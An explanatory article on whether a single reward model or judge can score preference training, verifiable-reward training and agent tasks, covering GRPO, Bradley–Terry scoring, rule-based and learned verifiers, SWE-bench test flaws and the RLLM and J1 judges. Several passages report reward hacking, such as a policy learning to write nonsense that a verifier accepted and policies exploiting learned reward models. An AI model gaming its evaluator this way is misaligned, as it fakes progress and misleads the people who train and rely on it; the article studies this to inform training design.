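# Can one reward model serve preference training, verifiable-reward training and agent tasks?

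## What is a reward model, and what would it mean to share one?

A reward model is a model trained to score the outputs of another model, usually a large language model, so that reinforcement learning can improve them. Developers first pretrain the language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. They then post-train it to act as an assistant, solve mathematics problems or operate software as an agent. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which the model attempts a task, receives a score for each attempt, and is updated to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

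Developers have usually scored each kind of work differently. For conversation, they use a reward model that imitates human preferences. For mathematics and code, they mostly use a program that checks the answer, and for agents, they check whether the agent reached its goal. Researchers now ask whether one trained evaluator could score all three.

The answer matters for a large part of what AI companies spend on computing. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture by the textbook author Nathan Lambert (2026), shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of the total at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections. Figures for single models show the same trend. DeepSeek-R1, from January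 2025, used about 5% as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, while Beam, from October 2026, used more than 1.7 times as many. Lambert notes that chip-hours somewhat overstate the shift, because reinforcement learning runs generate text for much of their time and do less arithmetic per hour.

### How a score changes a language model

The language model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy receives a prompt and samples several responses, which differ because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. An evaluator scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the adjustment to the direction that makes a response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. If the number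 is negative, the weights move the opposite way. The update contains no other information about what the trainers wanted, so a mistaken score trains the policy as effectively as a correct one.

Raw scores make poor multipliers. If every response scores between 7 and 9, all of them would become more likely, good and bad alike. Algorithms therefore convert each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than some average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, takes the average over the whole group of attempts at the same prompt, including the one being scored:

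advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question four times and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how much each update can gain from changing a response's probability, which keeps training stable.

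GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for responses to the same prompt, so rewards of 10, 0, 0, 10 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 1. A shared evaluator used with GRPO therefore has to separate good from bad responses to the same prompt, but a score of 0.8 need not mean the same for a poem as for a proof. Scale matters again when trainers add several rewards for one response, because the reward with the larger spread dominates the sum.

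Trainers also penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, kept a frozen copy of the starting model and subtracted a term from the reward:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the reward model's score, and π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities of the response under the current policy and the starting model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response 100 times as likely, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with a β of 0.1 the penalty lowers the score by 0.46. Averaged over many responses, the penalty measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so most papers call it the KL penalty.

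This is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which further training against a reward model raises the score while true quality falls. The further the policy's responses move from those the reward model was trained on, the less reason there is to trust the score. The other remedy is to train the reward model on fresh data. On-policy data are responses sampled from the policy currently in training, while off-policy data come from other models. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which labellers compare outputs of the latest policy and the reward model is trained again on those comparisons, though most of their comparisons came from earlier, supervised models.

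A reward model can also improve outputs without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N, the policy samples N responses and the user receives only the one that the reward model scores highest. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, gives an example with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, where best-of-4 returns the first response. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, the method becomes rejection sampling.

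### Where the reward comes from

| Source of reward | What it scores | What counts as truth | What the score looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to human comparisons | A response to a prompt, alone or beside another | The choices of human labellers | A number with no fixed zero, or a preference |
| Check of an answer or program | The final answer, or the behaviour of the code | A reference answer or a set of tests | Usually 1 or 0 |
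| Check of an agent's goal | What the agent did, or the state it left behind | A target state, a set of tests or a record of correct actions | Usually pass or fail, sometimes partial credit |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exists because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls human preferences a proxy signal for exactly this reason. People find it hard to give an essay a consistent mark out of ten and much easier to say which of two essays they prefer, so developers collect comparisons and convert them into scores. The conversion uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

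P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

To fit the reward model, developers show it pairs in which a labeller has chosen one response and rejected the other, and they minimise the loss

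loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

averaged over all pairs. If the labeller chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the larger loss pushes the two scores harder towards the opposite order. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, the usual architecture is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number.

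InstructGPT was the first well-known language model trained with this procedure. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The results made RLHF famous, as labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the comparisons were noisy. Two labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, and reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had not seen. Ouyang and colleagues also had labellers put helpfulness first when collecting training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same pair of responses could have earned opposite labels in the two phases. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues more generally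 that preferences drift, depend on context and have many dimensions, which a scalar score reduces to one number.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the labellers with a check of correctness. Kyars's *What is RLVR?* lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, tool use and agent environments among the areas where such checks exist. The simplest evaluator is a rule-based verifier, a program that applies a fixed test. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the verifiers used to train the model that made RLVR famous. The policy had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Responses also earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting their reasoning inside the required tags.

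DeepSeek first applied these rules to a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and called the result R1-Zero. Over training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning because it had observed that policies exploit such models during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process.

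Simple rules often fail, however, because a correct answer can take many forms (a fraction, a decimal, a sentence, a label on a diagram), and a program that matches strings will reject some of them. Developers then use a model, called a learned verifier, to decide whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes using OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in this role for general visual tasks. The reference answer gives a learned verifier information that a preference model lacks, but the verifier can still accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right, is the greater concern for training because the policy will learn to produce more of whatever is rewarded.

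Agents are scored on a trajectory, which is the full record of an attempt, including messages, actions, tool calls and what the tools returned. For an agent that books flights, a program might check the airline's database afterwards for the right booking. Other checks score each action separately. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an agent that operates a phone one point if its type of action matches the recorded correct one, and another if a click lands within 0.14 of the screen's diagonal from the recorded spot. On a phone with 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, that allows an error of about 368 pixels, a third of the screen's width, so a click on the neighbouring button could earn both points. A reward can therefore be verifiable, in the sense that a program computes it from recorded facts, and still be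 only a loose check on whether the agent did the right thing.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats human preferences and verifiable outcomes as the field's two paradigms, and calls training on verifiable outcomes the dominant approach for building both reasoning models and agents. On that view, agent training is a branch of RLVR. It deserves separate treatment here because an agent's goal is often harder to check than an arithmetic answer, and because a long trajectory could also be evaluated with a process reward model, which scores the steps of an attempt as well as, or instead of, its result.

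### Numbers, written judgements and pairs

The Bradley–Terry model with its extra layer is a scalar reward model. It takes a response and outputs one number, with no reasoning that a person could inspect. A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a score or a preference. It can be an ordinary chat model with suitable instructions. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt with instructions to compare two assistants' answers, explain the comparison briefly, and then declare a winner or a tie. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the answers' order and length, because both influence judges' verdicts. DeepSeek took similar precautions when it used its V3 model to produce preference data for R1. It requested each verdict four times with the order of the responses shuffled, averaged the results, and discarded pairs with a small difference.

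Evaluators also differ in whether they take one response or two as input. A Bradley–Terry model is trained on pairs but then scores responses one at a time, while a pairwise judge needs two responses whenever it runs. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements, while scoring each response individually takes 16.

Another, deeper mismatch is that a verifier's verdict is absolute, while a preference is relative. An answer of 7 is right or wrong regardless of the other attempts, but a labeller comparing two wrong proofs may well prefer the more readable one. Developers can express correctness as a preference by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one, and Lambert points out that a model trained this way is still an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Only differences between scores have meaning in such a model, so no particular score marks an answer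 as correct. An evaluator meant for both jobs has to produce both kinds of verdict, or its users have to choose a threshold and justify it.

### What sharing could mean

DeepSeek-R1 illustrates what a shared reward model would replace. R1-Zero could reason, but it mixed languages and wrote poorly, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. The last stage used four evaluators. Rules scored the mathematics, code and logic. A reward model fitted to 66,000 preference pairs scored the helpfulness of only the final summary that a user would read. Another, fitted to 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the safety of both the reasoning and the summary. A formula measured the proportion of words in the target language. Only the final 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps included the preference rewards, because DeepSeek found that longer exposure could lead the policy to exploit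 them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, interprets the order of the stages as deliberate, with rules used first, while the reasoning skills are fragile, and learned rewards introduced once those skills are solid.

The division persists in newer systems. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes a "bifurcated reward framework", with verifiers in one part and a pairwise generative reward model plus penalties in the other. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) instead proposes that one language model that reasons before scoring can provide the reward for easily checked tasks, hard-to-check tasks and tasks with no correct answer.

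Sharing a reward model can mean different things. The most ambitious version uses the same weights for many tasks, so that one model scores a poem, a proof and a software agent's work. Another version uses the same weights for many policies, as when a company trains one reward model and applies it to each language model it builds. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this when they used only 6-billion-parameter reward models for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Success in one version is little evidence of success in the other. A reward model that works for many policies may score only conversation well, and even one that covers every task may fail when a new policy makes mistakes unlike any in the reward model's training data.

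Developers can also share the training recipe but keep separate weights. R1's helpfulness and safety models used the same training settings but different data and different losses. Or developers can share only the serving hardware, running several evaluators on one pool of chips behind one interface. This may save a good deal of money, but each model still evaluates only what it did before. Below, a shared reward model means one trained evaluator, with the same weights, used for several kinds of task or several policies. Shared recipes, shared hardware and arrangements such as specialist teachers are alternatives to it.

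The most obvious reason to want a shared reward model is the cost of labels. Training InstructGPT took tens of thousands of prompts with human rankings, and a developer who builds separate evaluators for law, medicine and customer service has to pay for a similar set of rankings for each one. A shared model would need fewer labels per field if what it learns about good explanations in one field carries over to the next, but whether it does has to be tested.

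Another reason to share a reward model is consistency across tasks. An agent that repairs a program has to pass the tests and describe the change to a person, and it would be odd to reward candour in conversation but ignore it in that description. Separate evaluators can reward conflicting behaviour in one policy without anyone noticing, because each looks sensible on its own data. A single evaluator also gives auditors one place to look for bias or for weaknesses that a policy could exploit. However, a weakness in the only evaluator affects every task that depends on it, whereas a flaw in R1's safety model could not have corrupted its mathematics scores.

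The reason with most force, I think many developers would agree, is coverage.

Exact checks can score only some of what people ask language models to do. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, while classification and question answering, which suit automatic scoring, made up about 18%. The open-ended tasks need a learned evaluator, and a shared reward model could apply to them what it has learned from tasks with known answers. These tasks also carry the greatest risk. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward design, points out that without a verifiable signal every reward function is a proxy, and a policy can satisfy the proxy without reasoning any better.

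## How well can a learned model grade mathematics, code and other checkable answers?

The simplest rule-based verifiers for mathematics check whether the final answer and the reference are the same string. Better ones, such as Hugging Face's open-source Math-Verify, parse both into symbolic expressions and use algebra software to test whether they are equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. These checks take very little compute and return the same result every time.

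The main weakness of programs that check answers symbolically is that they can reject correct answers written in a different notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, by researchers at Meta and two American universities, lists several examples. In one, the reference was −4ni and the model wrote −4in, with the i in a different typeface. In another, both answers contained the same infinite product, but the reference indexed it with n and the model used m. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a program that rejected 45° when the reference was π/4. The two are equal only as angles, so grading them requires knowing what the question asked.

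Huang and colleagues also measured how often such errors occur. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets common in reinforcement learning, collected two responses to each, and had GPT-4o label every response against the reference answer. Two people checked a sample of these labels and almost always agreed with them. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three popular rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more, so nearly every answer they accepted was right. Their recall, the share of right answers that they accepted, was lower, averaging 86% for a verifier that mostly matches strings and 93% for Math-Verify. On a dataset that also covers subjects such as physics and finance, Math-Verify's recall was only 47%. Recall also fell as the responding models got stronger, because stronger models solve harder questions, which have more complicated answers.

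Rejecting a right answer does more harm than leaving it unscored. Suppose a policy answers a question four times, three answers are right, and the verifier rejects one of the three for its notation. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and GRPO's advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1, so the update discourages the rejected right answer exactly as much as the wrong one. The policy then learns partly to write answers the verifier can read, which is harmless but is not mathematical skill. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these errors to ordinary words in the response or the reference, and uses a small model to review the answers that a rule-based verifier rejects.

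Many questions do not have answers that rules could verify. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a collection of exam questions had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. These are rough figures for one collection, and they do not appear in the version of the paper published in 2026. The collection is also messier than most. The reference answers to its school mathematics problems average 34 to 54 words, compared with about one in the standard datasets MATH and GSM8K.

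Developers could respond by asking only questions with simple answers, but multiple-choice options can inflate a model's score. PrincipiaBench, a test set from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, has about 2,200 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Some come from a multiple-choice exam, with the options removed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 69.1% on these with the options and 57.2% without them, partly because a model can work backwards from a list of candidates. The same researchers trained a small model separately on three sets of questions about the same topics. Its average across several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8 when the training answers were mathematical objects, to 31.2 when they were numbers, and to 25.2 when they were multiple-choice options. Numerical questions gave almost all of the benefit, so anyone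 who prefers exact checks can reasonably rewrite questions to have numerical answers where the subject allows it.

### Unit tests

The usual exact check for code is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and compare its behaviour with what the developer expects. The reward is typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Tests avoid the notation problem, since two programs that look nothing alike can both pass, but they can be wrong in two ways.

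Tests that cover too few cases can pass incorrect programs. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use only the lists [5, 2] and [9, 4, 1], a program that returns the first number earns the full reward. Tests can also fail correct programs by checking for requirements that weren't in the task.

The best evidence on the second error concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 developers screened the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The screening missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited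 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description had not requested.

One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so any solution that named its function differently crashed before the tests could check its behaviour. Another task described one bug in a number-theory function, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three bugs.

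OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, even if every unaudited task is sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI recommended using a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious problems in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

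SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, not a training set, but trainers build rewards from the same kind of test, so the audit suggests what a policy might learn from flawed ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it cited a release of Django, a web framework, that had introduced a parameter the tests required but the description did not. Rewards based on flawed tests would favour remembering or guessing such names over fixing the bug. How often tests pass wrong programs is less clear, and the audit was unlikely to show this because it covered tasks that a model kept failing.

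### How a learned verifier works

A learned verifier receives the question, the reference answer, and either the policy's full response or only its final answer. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from physics. The question asks for the work done in pushing a box, the reference answer is 4.9 J, and the policy answers 4.9 N·m. A rule-based verifier rejected this answer, but a learned verifier accepted it because a joule is a newton-metre.

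The verifier then produces a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Su and colleagues prompt it for only a yes or a no and instruct it to answer no whenever the solution is unclear or incomplete. More context does not always help, and Huang and colleagues left out the question when they used small models with no special training as verifiers, to stop the models from overthinking.

The simplest way to turn the verdict into a reward is to give 1 for yes and 0 for no. A graded reward uses the verifier's confidence instead, taken from the probabilities that it assigns to the two words before it writes either:

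reward = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.75. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had already used the probability of "Yes" as a score, though without a reference answer.

General-Reasoner's verifier, General-Verifier, has only 1.5 billion parameters. To train it, Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 answer questions from the web that already had human-written answers, then compare its own answers with the human ones. The small model learned to reproduce these comparisons, including the reasoning. In policy training, a response with no recognisable final answer earned −0.5. An accepted answer earned 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differed from the reference's, which discourages padding around a correct answer.

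Ma and colleagues used this verifier to train policies on about 230,000 questions from mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance and other fields. To remove trivial and broken questions, they dropped any that Gemini answered correctly in all eight attempts or in none. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba improved from 51.6% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 34.8% to 48.3% on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems. These gains come from the new questions and the new verifier together, so they do not show how much the verifier contributed.

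*Crossing the Reward Bridge* isolates the verifier better, because its policies learn from the same questions under different rewards. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice college exam questions into open questions by removing the wrong options. The questions covered at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and civil engineering. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 40,000 of these questions and had the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge four responses to each. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on the resulting 160,000 verdicts. The verifier therefore learned from answers that a policy produces during training, including badly formatted ones.

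The policy started at 15.0% accuracy on the exam questions. Training raised accuracy to 24.2% with an exact-match rule, 27.3% with the learned verifier's yes-or-no verdicts, and 31.2% with the verifier's graded reward. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy with the learned verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%.

These results convince me that the learned verifier did better than exact matching, but not that its advantage is as large as measured. Exact matching is much cruder than Math-Verify and works poorly on short verbal answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final test, so the policies may partly have learned what that model tends to accept. People disagreed with its verdicts on about 7% of 500 test answers, a rate about as large as the gain over the rule. On benchmarks outside the training data, the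 learned verifier's advantage shrank to 1.0 points in mathematics and 2.3 points in general reasoning.

One verifier may not suit every policy. In the same experiments, when Su and colleagues trained a different policy, DeepSeek-Math-7B, their small verifier did worse than the rule in mathematics, with an average of 40.6% for the graded reward and 23.1% for yes-or-no verdicts, against 49.3% for the rule. The 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the rule. The small verifier had been trained on a Qwen policy's answers, and it may have been less accurate on answers written in another model's style.

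### Which verifier people agree with

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares rules and models directly, using cases where the two disagreed. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models answered PrincipiaBench problems, and both the rule-based Math-Verify and the model o3 judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. The researchers sampled 100 answers that only Math-Verify had accepted and 100 that only o3 had accepted. Eight people labelled 50 answers each, so every answer had two labels. The 168 answers whose two labels matched became Principia VerifyBench.

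People sided with o3 in 158 of the 168 cases (94%) and with Math-Verify in 10. When the two verifiers disagree about a complicated answer, o3 is therefore nearly always the one to trust. The benchmark leaves out every answer on which they agreed, so these figures don't measure Math-Verify's overall accuracy.

Math-Verify's precision and recall on the benchmark imply that it also erred in both directions, wrongly rejecting 70 answers and wrongly accepting 88. The near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues measured on simpler answers therefore does not hold for every kind of mathematics. However, the sample was built from disagreements, so it cannot show how common wrong acceptances are.

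Other general-purpose models did about as well as o3. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people in 95% of cases, and Qwen3-4B, small enough to run on a laptop, agreed in 92%. General-Verifier agreed in only 83%, despite its specialised training.

### Rules and learned verifiers inside training

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers matters only if it leads to better policies. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems. With Math-Verify as the only source of reward, the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model also rechecked every answer that Math-Verify had rejected, the average rose to 57.3, and training took about 26% longer.

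On a fixed test, the second model recovered only about half of the right answers that the rules had missed, and about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. It still helped, probably because the rules had already handled the easy cases. The 2.3-point gap between the best checkpoints of the two runs is weak evidence by itself, but hybrids of this kind also beat the rules on another mathematics dataset (60.6 against 58.7) and on general science (45.0 against 41.4).

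However, a better score on the fixed test did not guarantee a better policy. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to verify answers, its precision and recall both improved. But the policy trained with it peaked at 55.6 and then collapsed because it had learned to write nonsense that the verifier accepted.

Principia reports a similar comparison with two kinds of training data. DeepScaleR is a collection of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The paper's own Principia Collection has about 249,000 synthetic problems whose answers are the same kinds of mathematical object as in PrincipiaBench. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, started with an average score of 13.3.

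| Source of reward | After training on DeepScaleR | After training on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for competition problems, where a free program came within two points of a large model, but it determined whether training worked at all for complicated answers. Most surprisingly, training with General-Verifier lowered the score to 9.5, even though its judgments matched people's far more often than Math-Verify's did on Principia VerifyBench. Its figures there imply a false positive rate of about 15% (14 of the 93 answers that people had judged wrong), which may have been enough to train the policy towards wrong answers.

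General-Verifier had done well in Huang and colleagues' experiments on the other mathematics dataset and on general science. It most likely did better there because the answers were closer to the short ones it was trained on, and because it judged only answers that the rules had rejected. So a learned verifier's reliability depends on the kind of answer, and a developer cannot assume that a verifier that works for school physics will also work for matrices.

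### What a reference answer contributes

With a reference answer, the verifier only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, without solving the problem itself. Su and colleagues argue that judging a response without a reference is as hard as finding its first mistake, and the evidence mostly supports their view that comparing answers is much easier. Qwen3-4B scores below 30% on PrincipiaBench when it answers without extended reasoning, yet it judged 92% of the contested answers in Principia VerifyBench correctly.

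Comparing an answer with a reference still requires some knowledge of the subject, such as that a joule is a newton-metre, or that the number of ways to choose 4 things from n is n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Comparison also gets harder as answers get longer. Su and colleagues report agreement between models and people on exam answers of about four words, and they leave long proofs to future work. A reference solution helps even less with code, because two correct programs can have almost nothing in common. Developers therefore run tests instead.

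The reference can also be wrong. For the Principia Collection, GPT-OSS-120B attempted each problem eight times, and the researchers took an answer as the reference if at least five attempts agreed. Counting the votes also required a verifier, which sometimes marked answer A as equivalent to B, and B to C, but not A to C. A policy trained on these problems learns to match GPT-OSS-120B's majority answers. That may be good enough for a 4-billion-parameter policy, but it is a poor standard for a policy that is better at mathematics than GPT-OSS-120B.

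If a good reference answer exists, a separate verifier may not be necessary. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) proposes training the policy to make that answer more probable, without grading the policy's own answers. The method matched or beat training with a learned verifier on several benchmarks, used less compute, and left no verifier for the policy to exploit.

Without a reference answer, a learned model has to judge the solution itself. It can do this well when the problems are easy. In *Generative Verifiers*, a 9-billion-parameter model chose among several solutions to grade-school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers, and raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. The paper that introduced PrincipiaBench also proposes a method called RLLM, whose single reasoning judge is meant to handle harder problems too.

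## Can one trained judge cover both checkable and open-ended tasks?

The argument for a single judge is that language models can follow instructions. Developers can tell a generative judge what to look for each time they use it, so they could use the same model to compare an equation with a reference answer and then to pick the kinder of two condolence letters.

Some skill at judging might also carry over from checkable to open-ended tasks. A judge that needs no reference answer would let developers train on unsolved problems, which matters more as policies improve.

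### How RLLM trains its judge and its policy

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* tests this idea with RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model). The paper's main experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers took problems whose answers rules cannot easily check and sampled 16 responses to each from the policy they meant to train. This was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters.
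2. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, acted as teacher and labelled each response correct or incorrect. The researchers balanced the two labels, which left 18,774 examples.
3. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge these responses. It wrote out its reasoning and then a score, and earned a reward of 1 if the score matched the teacher's label and 0 otherwise.
4. The trained judge scored eight responses from the policy to each of 3,000 problems, and GRPO updated the policy on those scores.

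The third step turns judging into a task with a checkable answer, so RLVR can be used to train the judge itself. *J1* (2025), a paper from Meta, had introduced this way of training judges. Its judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer for comparison, and recheck their first assessment. When a judge compares two responses, J1 also rewards it for giving the same verdict if their order changes.

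One of the J1 judges, again built on Qwen3-32B, can score single responses and compare pairs with the same weights. Whitehouse and colleagues report that it beat OpenAI's o3 and the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks, although its training data were entirely synthetic. This is encouraging for a shared judge, but one set of weights may not be equally reliable on every task. According to a 2026 poster on *J1*, Qwen3-32B without J1 training was 85.2% accurate when judging answers to competition mathematics, 55.9% on short programs and 53.6% on graduate-level science questions.

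### What the judge added

The RLLM paper compares its judge with Math-Verify and with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model that led a public ranking of reward models. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training. The average before training was 35.2.

| Source of reward | Reference answer? | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
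|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork scalar reward model | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained 32B judge | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Math-Verify | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained 32B judge | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |

The judge's widest lead over Math-Verify, 7.5 points, is on the hard-to-check problems, but the researchers selected those problems because rules could not validate their answers. A fairer comparison tests each method on the data that suit it, and there the judge leads by 3.8 points, 43.4 to 39.6. On easily checked problems with references, it leads by only 1.2 points. The five competitions have about 30 problems each, so that is roughly two problems out of 150. Math-Verify also needs almost no compute to run.

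The comparison with the scalar model is more one-sided. The better judges were all good at reasoning, and neither size nor written judgements alone can explain their advantage. When the researchers simply prompted Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own responses, the policy reached 38.8, ahead of the policies trained with each of the three scalar reward models they tried, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older chat model from Meta, also wrote its judgements out, but the policy trained on its scores reached only 35.7.

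A judge without special training produced most of the improvement. The policy reached 41.9 with an ordinary Qwen3-32B and a suitable prompt, and training the judge added 1.5 points. So a developer with access to a strong reasoning model can get most of the benefit by prompting it to grade.

Surprisingly, the judge also did as well without reference answers as with them, even though its accuracy on held-out responses was 92% with references and about ten points lower without. The extra errors seem not to have mattered for a policy this small on problems of this kind.

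All of this concerns mathematics, except for one physics test on which the policy improved from 15.6 to 18.8. The instruction-following experiment used a different judge, Qwen3-1.7B, which was prompted to compare its own responses and had not been trained as a judge. The detailed results in Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* show this, although the caption of the paper's main chart names the trained 32B judge for both kinds of task.

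That judge did reasonably well when used to train a policy on 1,000 real user prompts. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o compares the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, and a correction removes the advantage of longer responses. The policy's win rate there rose from 37.5% to 43.9% with the judge, compared with 43.0% with the Skywork model. On the hard prompts of another benchmark, ArenaHard 2.0, it rose from 6.4% to 8.5% with the judge but didn't improve with Skywork. In creative writing, another scalar model, Athene, scored slightly higher than the judge, at 15.8% against 14.7%.

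RLLM therefore shows that one recipe works for both kinds of task with separate judges, but not that a single judge can cover both. The experiments never used a judge trained on mathematics to reward conversation, and a shared reward model in the strict sense would have to handle both.

The mathematics judge evaluated one response at a time, while the instruction-following judge compared every pair of responses in both orders, which takes 56 judgements for eight responses instead of 8. When the small judge scored responses singly, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 40.1% and the hard-prompt rate to 5.3%, below where the policy had started. A shared judge could learn both modes, as the J1 judge did, but open-ended work would take several times more compute.

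### A judge much stronger than its policy

Training a judge helped only when the judge was already much better than the policy. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own responses, training hardly changed its accuracy, and the policy trained with it scored 37.8, one point lower than with the untrained judge. The same training raised the 32B judge's accuracy by ten points. The researchers call the difference in ability between judge and policy the generator-verifier gap and consider it essential.

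In the main experiment the judge had 19 times as many parameters as the policy, and the teacher that labelled its training data was larger still. The researchers report similar conclusions for policies with 8 billion parameters. But a company training its strongest model has no judge 19 times larger. It could give the judge more time, tools or a reference answer. Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.6 points from its own untrained judgements, which suggests that a judge no stronger than its policy still has some use. Whether that holds for a frontier model is an open question.

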